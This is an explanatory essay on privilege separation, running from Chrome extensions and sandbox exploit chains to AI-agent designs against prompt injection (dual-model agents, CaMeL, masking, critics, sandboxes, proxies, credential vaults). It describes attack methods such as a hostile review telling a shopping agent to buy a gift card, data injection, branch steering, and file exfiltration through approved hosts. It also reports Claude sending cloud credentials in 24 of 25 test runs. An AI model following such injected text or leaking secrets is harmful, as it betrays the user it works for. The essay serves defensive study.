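Extensions are programs that users add to a browser, such as ad blockers and password managers. They read pages written by strangers and have rights that those pages lack. Firefox extensions used to run with the user's full rights, so a page that exploited a bug in one could read files or start programs. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (2010), Barth, Felt, Saxena and colleagues examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed fewer rights than they had.

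They proposed dividing each extension into as many as three parts, and Chrome adopted the design:

- The content script runs alongside a web page. It can read and change the page, but to do anything else it has to send a message to the core.
- The core holds the permissions that the extension's developer asked for, such as access to particular sites. It has no direct contact with web pages.
- The native binary, which most extensions don't need, is an ordinary program with the user's full rights. It takes messages only from the core.

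A malicious page would have to take over the content script and then find a message that makes the core misbehave. Chrome also gives the content script its own set of JavaScript objects, so a page can't replace a function that the content script calls.

This design separates reading from acting, much as some AI agents now do, and it depends on thousands of outside developers using it well. Chrome enforces the boundary between the parts, but each developer decides which messages the core acts on. If the core carries out every request from its content script, a page that controls the content script can use the core's privileges.

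Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) reviewed 100 Chrome extensions for *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. Even so, Chrome's extension architecture mostly stopped web pages from attacking extensions directly. It did much less against an attacker on the user's network. For example, some extensions loaded scripts over unencrypted connections, so anyone who could tamper with the connection could substitute a different script, which then ran with the extension's rights.

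Dividing the extension didn't help in that case because the developer had brought untrusted code into the privileged part. Carlini and colleagues calculated that banning both scripts loaded over unencrypted connections and scripts written directly into an extension's pages would have prevented 47 of the 50 most severe vulnerabilities. Chrome later imposed both bans. They worked better than advice to developers could, because an extension that violated them didn't run properly.

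### The Gemini panel

Chrome has since gained another privileged part, a side panel where Google's Gemini model can see the user's screen and carry out tasks. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found a flaw in the panel that could have let a malicious extension run its own JavaScript there. Google patched the flaw, CVE-2026-0628, in Chrome 143 in January 2026.

Extensions routinely run scripts to change the web pages that their permissions cover. The panel, however, had rights that extensions and web pages don't normally have. According to Palo Alto Networks, these included access to the camera, the microphone and local files. The user would have had to install the malicious extension, but it could then have gone well beyond the permissions the user had approved.

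This attack resembled Glazunov's attack on the downloads page. In both cases, Google had built a privileged feature as a web page, and the attacker found a way to run a script there. The panel attack wasn't prompt injection, because the attacker's code ran in the panel and the model didn't have to follow any hostile text.

Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says that Chrome's bounty programme now has reward categories for problems in AI features. But Chromium's guide for bug-hunting agents doesn't count it as a security bug when someone types a crafted prompt and gets misleading or harmful output.

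### Whether separation raised the cost of attacks

The 2008 vulnerability study couldn't show how hard an attacker would find it to get out of the sandbox. Later attacks give some idea.

| Attack | Year | Flaws used | What the attacker reached | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinkie Pie, Pwnium | 2012 | 6 | The user's full rights | $60,000 |
| Sergey Glazunov, Pwnium | 2012 | About 14 | The user's account | $60,000 |
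| Operation ForumTroll | 2025 | At least 2 | The browser process, then spyware | None (criminal attack) |
| Calif | 2026 | 5 | The graphics process | $117,000 |
| XBOW | 2026 | 3 | Code running outside the renderer's sandbox | $250,000 |

All of these attacks needed more than one bug, where one had been enough in the browsers of 2007, so separation made attackers do more work. But the chains haven't grown longer over time, and their length is a poor measure of difficulty, since three hard flaws may take more skill to exploit than 10 easy ones. The bugs can also be hard to count. Google's developers first put Glazunov's chain at roughly 10 bugs and later at 14 "or thereabouts", because it included design quirks and missing safeguards as well as plain bugs.

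Google's reward for a full attack on Chrome rose from $60,000 in 2012 to $250,000 in 2025, which suggests that such attacks became harder to find or more valuable to stop. Google sets these rewards itself, so they aren't market prices. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* acknowledges that exploit brokers may pay more. An attacker with a working attack could probably have sold it for at least as much as Google offered.

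Operation ForumTroll is the best evidence here because it shows what real attackers had to do to get past the compartments. They needed one exploit to run code in the renderer and another to escape it. They sent each victim a personal link that soon stopped working, which would have helped them keep the exploits secret. Kaspersky attributed the campaign to a state-sponsored group and later linked it to Memento Labs (Kaspersky, 2025), the successor to the spyware company HackingTeam. These attackers were well funded and chose their victims, so the campaign does not show that anyone with a web page could do the same.

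Kaspersky never obtained the exploit for the renderer, but Google could still stop the attack by fixing the escape, because the rest of the chain couldn't reach the computer without it. Separation gives defenders this advantage however long the chain is. This evidence is limited because it comes from an attack that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many others went undetected.

### What AI does to long chains

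The usual argument for separation is that each extra flaw an attacker needs takes more skilled labour, so a long enough chain of flaws deters all but the richest attackers. In 2026, AI made that labour much cheaper.

XBOW, which builds AI tools for finding security flaws, won the first $250,000 reward under the rules Google introduced in April 2026 for full attacks on Chrome. In *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, Dolan-Gavitt (2026) says the company built the attack between August 2 and August 7. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that a team of four would have needed six to nine months before language models. XBOW's first submission had taken two months.

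The company divided the attack into parallel efforts with narrower goals instead of asking one agent to produce all of it. This approach suits a compartmentalized browser because each boundary is a fairly separate problem. The chain used flaws in the JavaScript engine, an image decoder and Chrome's crash-reporting software. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the model was publicly available and that Google has fixed all three flaws. Calif's researchers also used AI for most of their work, including Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

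In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws in Firefox than at exploiting them. The few exploits it wrote worked only in a test setup without the browser's sandbox. The next month, Anthropic reported that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had chained several flaws to escape a browser's sandbox. Mozilla used that model to find flaws in Firefox, then fixed them.

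Defenders have the same tools and can also see their own bug reports and change the code. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major versions combined. One bug that Google's AI system found earlier in the year had been in Chrome more than 13 years. It let a compromised renderer trick the browser process into reading local files, a kind of request the 2008 design was supposed to refuse. The bug survived even though many experts had studied that boundary, so the absence of a known escape was never good evidence that none existed.

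Google rightly argues that each bug it fixes is one fewer for attackers to use, but the figures also show how many bugs there were. Nobody outside Google can tell from the total how many of the 1,072 would have helped an attacker escape a sandbox, or how many similar bugs remain.

Google's Chrome bug bounties reflect the same change. By March 2026, Google had already received more bug reports than in all of 2025. That spring, it cut its base reward for a memory bug to $500, as SecurityWeek reports. In October, it raised the base reward to $2,000 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*). It still offered $250,000 for a complete attack. Single bugs had become plentiful, and Google was paying mainly for proof that someone could do real damage with them.

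The case for separation now depends less on how expensive a chain is to build and more on how easily it breaks. Suppose defenders have an even chance of fixing each flaw before an attacker uses it, and the flaws are independent. An attack that needs one flaw survives half the time, one that needs three survives one time in eight, and one that needs six survives one time in 64. Real attackers do better because they can replace a flaw that gets fixed, and AI makes replacements easier to find. Flaws also aren't fully independent, as the bug shared by the two Pwnium winners shows. Still, a longer chain gives defenders more chances to break it, even when the attacker's labour costs almost nothing.

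How much this helps depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Chromium's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix and work out the flaw before most people have the update. A fix in the source code has typically taken weeks to reach the version most people use. Google is moving to a major release every two weeks and is testing two security updates a week. Many users then put off restarting the browser, sometimes for longer than the one or two days Google needs to prepare the fix. Google is therefore developing a way to replace the renderer and graphics processes one after another while Chrome keeps running, which is possible because they are separate.

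## How AI agents split reading from acting

Since 2023, several groups have designed AI agents the way Chromium's developers designed their browser, by assuming that an attacker will sometimes take over the part that reads untrusted content. In most of these designs, one model reads untrusted text but has no tools, while another plans and acts without seeing that text.

### Why training alone is not enough

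Developers already train models to ignore instructions in web pages, which is simpler than dividing an agent into separate parts. Florian Tramèr, who helped design a divided agent called CaMeL, says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have become quite a bit better at telling instructions from data but are "still very, very far from being reliable".

Published tests often made such defences look better than they were. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden output from a model), some of which reworded the prompt while others trained the model on known attacks. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks or general search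 programs with small computing budgets.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which a program proposed an attack, observed how the defended model responded and used the result to improve the next attempt. More than 90% of these attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Two defences that reworded the prompt had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but they let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. People did even better. More than 500 took part in an online contest, and together they found a successful attack for every scenario.

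Training can still make successful attacks rarer. But when it fails in an undivided agent, the attacker can use every tool the agent has.

### The dual-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the agent into two models and a controller. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls tools. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools, and the design assumes it could "go rogue at any moment". The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools and carries data between the models.

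The privileged model must never receive text that the quarantined model produces, because that text could contain another injection. It receives only a variable name, such as $VAR1, and the controller keeps the contents. Willison allows an exception for answers that software can check, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a garden hose from a shop's page if it costs less than $30. The hose costs $45, and one review contains an instruction for AI shopping assistants to buy a gift card for a stranger. If the agent uses one model for both reading and acting, its harness puts the whole page, including the review, into the same prompt as the user's request. If the model follows the review, it produces a tool call for the gift card. The harness carries out the call because it is correctly formed and the user is logged in to the shop.

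A dual-model agent could handle the same request as follows:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model calls a tool to fetch the page. The controller stores the page as $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that the page has arrived.
3. The privileged model calls the quarantined model to find the hose's price in $VAR1. The controller inserts the page's text into that call.
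4. The quarantined model reads the page, including the review, and returns an answer. The controller checks that the answer is a number and compares it with $30.
5. The controller tells the privileged model whether the price is low enough, and the privileged model either buys the hose or stops.

The review may still take over the quarantined model in step 4, but that model can't buy anything, and an answer about gift cards would fail the check for a number. The split therefore keeps the attacker from choosing any purchase, but the attacker can still falsify one number. If the attacker makes the model report a price of $25, the agent buys a hose that costs more than the user wanted to pay.

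Willison's example was an email summary, which the controller shows to the user without passing it through the privileged model. A hostile email could still alter the summary to trick the user into pasting private data into an attacker's site. Willison called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would also undo the protection.

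### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues found that the dual-model pattern leaves a more serious gap. Their system, CaMeL, came out of Google DeepMind in March 2025 and was presented at the SaTML conference in 2026. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the gap with the team's example of a user who wants to send Bob a document that Bob requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

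The privileged model can plan this task without seeing the notes. But the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from them, and someone who has tampered with the notes can make it return a different address. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the entire plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before any model reads the notes. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one step at a time. It labels every value with its source and who may read it. When the program computes one value from another, the label carries over, so an address extracted from the notes is as untrusted as the notes. Tracking labels this way is a form of information-flow control. CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, but they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities gave a program the right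 to use a file.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as Python functions that receive the call, its arguments and their labels, and return "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for email might allow messages to any address the user trusts and require the user's approval for others. If an attacker changed the recipient's address to one the user doesn't trust, the policy would then require approval.

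Someone has to write and update these policies, and it is hard to decide how strict they should be. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample policies forbids a money transfer if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. A similar rule for shopping would block any purchase that relied on a price from an untrusted page until the user approved it. A looser rule would let the false $25 price through. Willison worries that people asked to approve too many actions will start approving everything.

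CaMeL's policies also apply to only one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". If a plan lacks a required approval, CaMeL may not detect this until it reaches the forbidden step, after doing all the earlier work. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore translate the plan into a simplified model of its possible paths and check that model before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, they send that path back to the privileged model as an example of what to repair. This check is possible because CaMeL has a complete plan at the start, whereas an undivided agent chooses each action as it goes.

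The main test for CaMeL has been AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated tools for office work, Slack, banking and travel. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. CaMeL's developers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" it. Schmidt Sciences, which funded the work, says that CaMeL stopped all known attacks and could still do most of its intended tasks.

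A separate test supports the claim about attacks but not the one about tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). It completed 31% of tasks while under attack, so the attacks hardly affected its work. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 of the ordinary tasks. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code for the comparison, which may have caused some of the failures. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, also found that it substantially reduced the number of tasks completed.

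### Agents that work from the screen

AgentDojo's tools have fixed meanings. A call to send an email always sends an email, so a policy can restrict it by recipient. An agent that operates a desktop mostly clicks and types, and a click at the same position might close a menu or delete an account, depending on what is on the screen. A planner without access to the screen also has no information about whether the browser is open or a cookie notice is covering the page.

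*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by having the privileged model write a plan with many branches. At each stage, the quarantined model describes the screen. Another quarantined call checks the description against a condition in the plan, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns true or false. The interpreter then follows the branch for that result. If the branch contains a click, the quarantined model supplies the button's position.

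These plans are much longer than CaMeL's. An average AgentDojo plan had 52 lines and about four branches, while an average plan for computer use had 213 lines and 40 branches. About half of each plan never ran, because it covered situations that didn't occur. The extra branches were necessary, though. On one set of 60 tasks, plans solved 11 within three attempts without this method and 35 with it.

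Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. The table shows how many tasks the divided agent could still do, out of those each screen-reading model had solved on its own.

| Screen-reading model | Tasks solved undivided | Still solved with one plan | Still solved with the best of five plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
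| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

The design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counts as solved if any of five plans works. The single-plan figure of 28% is closer to what a user would get, because a user can't pick the right plan in advance and an agent shouldn't attempt a purchase five times to see which attempt succeeds. The undivided Claude agent was limited to 15 steps, which cut its score to 38%, compared with a published 58% for up to 50 steps.

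Foerster and colleagues also report that the design raised the smallest model's overall score from 24% to 29%. The divided agent again had several attempts, three in this case, to reach the higher score. When only its first plan was counted, it scored about 22%, slightly worse than the undivided agent.

Results depended mainly on the planner. On the same 60 tasks, with five plans each, the three screen-reading models scored within four percentage points of one another. Of the nine planners tried on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved the most, 12. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer planners would probably do better.

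An attacker can't add a step to a plan that the privileged model has already written, but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice, and an agent whose plan includes dismissing cookie notices may click on it and land on the attacker's site. They tried two defenses, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the first one's answer, but their attacks got past both. They didn't use CaMeL's policies, which are hard to apply to a click without knowing what is under the pointer.

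### Masking part of a page

A planner that never sees the page has to guess what is on it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing the planner the page but hiding the parts that the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews, comments and advertisements.

The owner marks those parts in the page's code, and software replaces each one with a labelled placeholder before the agent sees the page. In the hose example, the shop's own price, menus and buttons stay visible, but a placeholder replaces the hostile review. The agent reads the $45 price and stops, without needing the quarantined model.

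Some tasks require information from the hidden text. The agent then identifies a placeholder, asks a question about the text it stands for and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from at most 10 options. A quarantined model reads that one item and answers. Software discards anything that doesn't fit the type, so the answer can't contain a sentence of instructions.

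Nikolić and colleagues built 10 mock websites with 100 tasks, and half of the tasks needed hidden text. Three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. On GitLab, a real code-sharing site, the agents solved most of 41 types of task, but not those that needed free text, such as a contributor's name or email address. The agents recovered all of the lost performance once they could request such text and a user approved each answer.

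Nikolić and colleagues also strengthened an existing set of 12 attacks on GitLab. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent, 8% against one whose prompt warned about them, and never against one that used masking. When the researchers deliberately left one hostile item unmasked, the rate rose to 6%, so the guarantee depends on correct labels. Labelling a site by hand took 15 to 30 rules. The researchers had a model infer the labels from the page's structure, with the text removed so that the model couldn't be attacked. The model missed none of the untrusted element types on Reddit, but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab.

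Masking offers protection only if the site's owner is honest, because an attacker who runs the site can mark anything on it as trusted.

### False data and the limits of the browser analogy

A compromised renderer in the 2008 browser could return a false bitmap, but a person looked at it and decided what to do next. A dual-model agent that only displays a summary works nearly the same way. The summary may be false, but nothing happens until the user acts on it.

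The comparison weakens when the agent acts on what the quarantined model returns. The agent uses the price of the hose to calculate whether to spend money, and no person looks at the price first. Checking that the price is a number doesn't make it true, just as Chromium's conversion of a PNG into a bitmap doesn't make what the image shows true.

Data injection exploits this by planting false data instead of an instruction, so that an agent doing its proper task makes the choice the attacker wants. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a version in which a model mistakes untrusted data for data from a trusted source because it doesn't interpret the markers between them strictly. The attacks worked on real web and coding agents. Keeping instructions apart from data doesn't stop them, since the attacker supplies only data.

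*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested masking against both kinds of attack on 28 linked test websites. The researchers assumed that an attacker's instructions would control any model that read them, much as Barth and colleagues assumed a working exploit. Masking stopped all 50 instruction attacks but did little against the six data injections. The table combines the results across task types into one completion rate for each model.

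| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, masking | Data injections that worked, no defence | Data injections that worked, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 43% | 77% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 56% | 50% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 58% | 40% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 49% | 53% | 50% |

Each data-injection figure comes from only 30 runs, so small differences between models mean little. But the overall result is credible, partly because Zverev also led the work on masking and had no reason to make it look bad. Masking also reduced task completion more here than in the original tests, partly because many of the new tasks needed free text, which this version of masking didn't let a user approve.

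Nikolić and colleagues had already warned about data injection. An attacker who wants to change a product's average rating must control many reviews, because masking sends each one to the quarantined model separately. Changing a single choice is easier. For example, an agent looking for a project by name may check each hidden name in turn and accept the first match. A single false "yes" can then lead the agent to the attacker's project. Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking all the candidates and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering.

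A related difficulty is that the agent's next step may depend on what the page contains. Sometimes the planner knows the options in advance, such as whether to buy the hose, and a yes-or-no answer is enough. In 15 of Zverev and colleagues' 56 tasks, an action had to depend on untrusted or private data. With masking, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 96% of these tasks but only 57% of the others, many of which required the answer to include hidden text.

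For other tasks, the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading untrusted text, as when a user asks an agent to follow repair instructions that a stranger posted on a forum. Foerster and colleagues consider this dependence on data the main limit on their design, although they found that many tasks were more predictable than they seemed. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that an agent could read the hidden text and then lose some of its rights, such as permission to leave the page. The SPIDES system similarly requires the user's approval for consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text.

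### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google chose a weaker split for the agent in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the planning model reads web pages and so remains vulnerable to prompt injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the planner proposes before Chrome carries it out.

The critic receives metadata about the proposed action but not the page's unfiltered content. It mainly checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If the planner proposes buying a gift card when the user asked for a hose, the critic should reject it. The planner then receives feedback and tries again, and it can hand control back to the user after repeated failures. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the same arrangement in Chrome's auto browse feature in August 2026.

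Parker and Berschadski both say CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's critic, but the two designs put the boundary in different places. CaMeL's planner never reads the untrusted text, so the text can't add a step to the plan. Chrome's planner does read it, and an attacker who takes over the planner can choose which actions to propose. The critic is a language model making a judgement, whereas CaMeL's interpreter applies fixed rules. An attacker could therefore keep proposing actions until the critic approved one, although Chrome may return control to the user first.

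The monitor in OpenSSH also checked another process's requests, but it could compare them with a short list of those allowed at each stage of the login. A shopping task has no such list, so the critic has to interpret what the user wanted. The critic would probably catch the gift card but miss the false price, because the user did ask to buy a hose.

The critic is practical because it lets the planner respond to whatever it finds on a page and doesn't require websites to label anything. Chrome's other defences include limits on which sites the agent can use, user confirmation before purchases, and spotlighting, which directs the planner to favour the user's instructions over the page's. Spotlighting was one of the two prompt-based defences that failed against more than 95% of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, though they didn't test it in Chrome. Parker and Berschadski don't report how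 often the critic stops an attack or wrongly blocks a legitimate action.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler way to decide when an agent needs a boundary. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
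- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three and can't be split into sessions with fresh context windows, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

Meta describes the rule as "inspired by the similarly named policy developed for Chromium" and also credits Willison's lethal trifecta. Only the first property comes directly from Chromium's rule. Meta divides that rule's "high privilege" into access to private data and the ability to act, and it leaves out the unsafe language. Agent developers have no equivalent to replacing C++ with Rust, because no available model is immune to prompt injection.

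This makes Meta's rule more permissive than a direct translation of Chromium's rule would be. If the model counts as the unsafe part, Chromium's rule would forbid any agent that reads untrusted pages from having high privilege. Meta's rule lets such an agent have either access to private data or the ability to act, but not both.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. For a research agent that has to visit arbitrary sites and fill in forms, Meta suggests a sandboxed browser with none of the user's logged-in sessions.

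An agent may also change its properties during a session. It could search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal company systems. It has to lose that ability first because injected text may still be in its context window when it reaches the private data.

Willison argues in the newsletter *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025) that Meta's rule improves on the lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft, by also covering harmful actions such as deleting files. He considers the rule the best practical advice available while no defence against injection is reliable.

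Meta's rule is easy to apply because it only requires counting an agent's properties, but it can miss problems that would show up by tracking individual values. In a dual-model agent, the quarantined model reads untrusted pages, while the privileged model holds the private data and the tools. Each model satisfies the rule by itself, but a false price can still pass from the quarantined model to the privileged one. Taken as a whole, an agent that shops from the user's accounts has all three properties, so Meta would require supervision. Meta warns that supervision can fail too, because a user may approve a request without reading it.

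## Operating-system and network limits around an agent

The software that carries out an agent's actions is an ordinary program, so the operating system can restrict it much as Chromium's sandbox restricts a renderer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends limiting the files the program can see, the network addresses it can reach, the environment variables it inherits and the credentials it can use. These limits hold regardless of the model's output. If a prompt injection causes an agent to try to open the user's tax returns, the attempt fails because the process lacks permission to read them.

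Training gives no such assurance. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that in one benchmark, prompt injections worked against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic therefore designs the outer boundary first and uses training and classifiers to make attempts to cross it less likely.

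### Containers and virtual machines

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the files, the network and the other programs on a machine. It starts quickly, but it shares the machine's kernel (the core of the operating system), so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape, but usually takes longer to start. Google's gVisor falls between the two. It sends a container's requests to a substitute kernel, so most of them never reach the real one.

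Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products.

| Product | Boundary | What the agent's code can reach by default |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files that last for one session |
| Claude Code, for programmers | Operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing |
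| Claude Cowork, for office work | Virtual machine on the user's computer | A folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder |

The choice depends partly on the user. A programmer can often tell whether a command is safe to run, but many Cowork users can't, so Cowork's boundary has to work without relying on their judgment.

A boundary protects only against what runs inside it. Cowork at first ran its whole harness in a virtual machine, so the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the harness out and left only code execution inside, a change it says reduced security only slightly.

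Claude Code's sandbox has wider gaps. According to Anthropic's documentation, it covers shell commands but not the built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages. Those tools follow separate permission rules, so blocking an address for shell commands doesn't block it for the web tool. When Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop. The sandbox is also off by default, and if it can't start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. Administrators can require the sandbox, or run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

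Isolation can also hinder defenders. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### File access

By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user lists those files as off limits. Writing is more restricted. The sandbox blocks changes to Claude Code's own settings, even inside the project folder, because a command that could edit them could give later commands more access.

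It also matters when a limit takes effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a project downloaded from a stranger included a settings file, and Claude Code acted on it at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making the program wait for the user's answer.

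An agent can also work on a copy of the project. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that gives each job a small virtual machine containing such a copy but none of the usual credential files. The agent's changes come back as a patch, a list of edits. A separate program on the host, which the agent can't reach, approves or refuses each file before the original changes. This resembles how Chromium handled site icons, with the untrusted side doing the work and the trusted side accepting only a simple result. But unlike a bitmap, which is only displayed, a patch contains code that somebody may later run. Ghosh therefore says that a complete record of approved changes doesn't prove the job was harmless.

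### The outbound proxy

An agent needs limits on both file and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access can send out any secret it can read, while one with unrestricted disk access can alter the system to regain network access.

The usual design removes the agent's direct connection and leaves one route, to a proxy outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a request goes through these steps:

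1. A sandboxed command asks the proxy to connect to a named host.
2. The proxy compares the name with lists of allowed and denied hosts. If the name is on neither list, the user or a classifier usually decides.
3. The proxy looks up the host's numerical address and refuses the connection if it leads only to the user's own machine or certain other local addresses.
4. The proxy opens the connection and passes the data along.

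By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic. Anthropic warns that the program inside the sandbox supplies the host name, so it may be able to reach a host that isn't on the list by giving a false name. Ghosh's system closes part of this gap by checking that the name in the encrypted connection matches the name in the request. Its virtual machine has no network card, so it can't look up addresses itself. The system passed all 13 of its developer's end-to-end checks, which shows that the parts work together but not how well they would resist a determined attacker.

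In a February 2026 test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing suspicious to detect. A dual-model agent would probably have failed too, because it trusts the user's request. A proxy that refused the unfamiliar address would have stopped the credentials from leaving.

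The proxy offers much less protection when the attacker can use an approved address. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its proxy allowed connections to them. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the approved list.

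Anthropic now describes approving an address as permitting everything an agent can do there. It fixed the flaw with another proxy, which accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the token issued for that session. That works because Anthropic controls both the proxy and the servers. A user who approves a large code-sharing site can't easily restrict uploads to one account. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security company Trail of Bits reports that its testers got data out of several agentic browsers through well-known permitted sites, including a search engine.

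Anthropic concludes that developers should distrust the parts they build themselves, because its custom proxy failed while gVisor and the virtual machines did not. That is good advice, but a well-tested proxy with the same list would have let the same files through, because the mistake was in the rule, as it was in many of the browser escapes. Willison (2026) praised the account because sandbox makers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for outsiders to judge them. It is still a company's report on its own products, and it can cover only the failures that somebody noticed.

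A list of addresses isn't enough by itself, because many tasks need private files, untrusted text and a network connection together. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that a single sandbox around the whole agent can't separate these. It proposes dividing the task into stages with different limits, so that no stage has both network access and untrusted content. The operating system then enforces the same kind of separation as the dual-model split.

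### Credentials held outside the agent

An agent's job often requires a password or an access key, but the agent doesn't need to see it. Similarly, OpenSSH's monitor in 2003 signed messages for a child process that never received the private key.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company adopted a similar arrangement for the agents it hosts. An early version kept the harness, the credentials and the code that Claude wrote in one container. An attacker only had to use a prompt injection to get Claude to look around its own environment, and could then use the credentials it found to start new sessions without the same restrictions. Anthropic considered giving the container weaker credentials, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with them, so it moved the credentials to a vault instead. When Claude calls an outside service, a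 proxy fetches the credential and makes the call, so neither the harness nor the sandbox holds it.

The new design also cut the median wait for the first output by about 60%. The harness no longer ran in the container, so a session could begin before its container existed, and many sessions never needed one.

Command-line programs read keys from their settings, so the sandbox holds a placeholder there instead of the real key. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how the real key replaces the placeholder at the edge of the network, and only in requests to domains the customer has approved for that key. In Claude Code, the proxy inserts a key in requests to every approved host unless the user specifies which hosts the key is for. Ghosh's system requires exact hosts, inserts the key in only one part of the request and removes it from any reply that repeats it.

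*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposed a common design for such services. A broker would give the agent short-lived credentials with narrow rights, and would separate the decision to grant a credential from its delivery. The proposal was one person's draft, submitted to the body that sets internet standards, and was due to expire in September 2026.

These arrangements prevent theft of the key but not its misuse. The proxy adds the real key to any acceptable request, including one caused by an injection, which makes it an example of Hardy's confused deputy. It can prevent some misuse by also checking what the request would do. Claude Code's web version, for example, has a proxy for git, the program programmers use to share code. Before attaching the real token, the proxy confirms that Claude is sending changes only to the branch chosen for the task. This check is possible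 because git has a small set of well-defined operations. It would be harder for an online shop, where the proxy would have to work out whether a particular click was a purchase.

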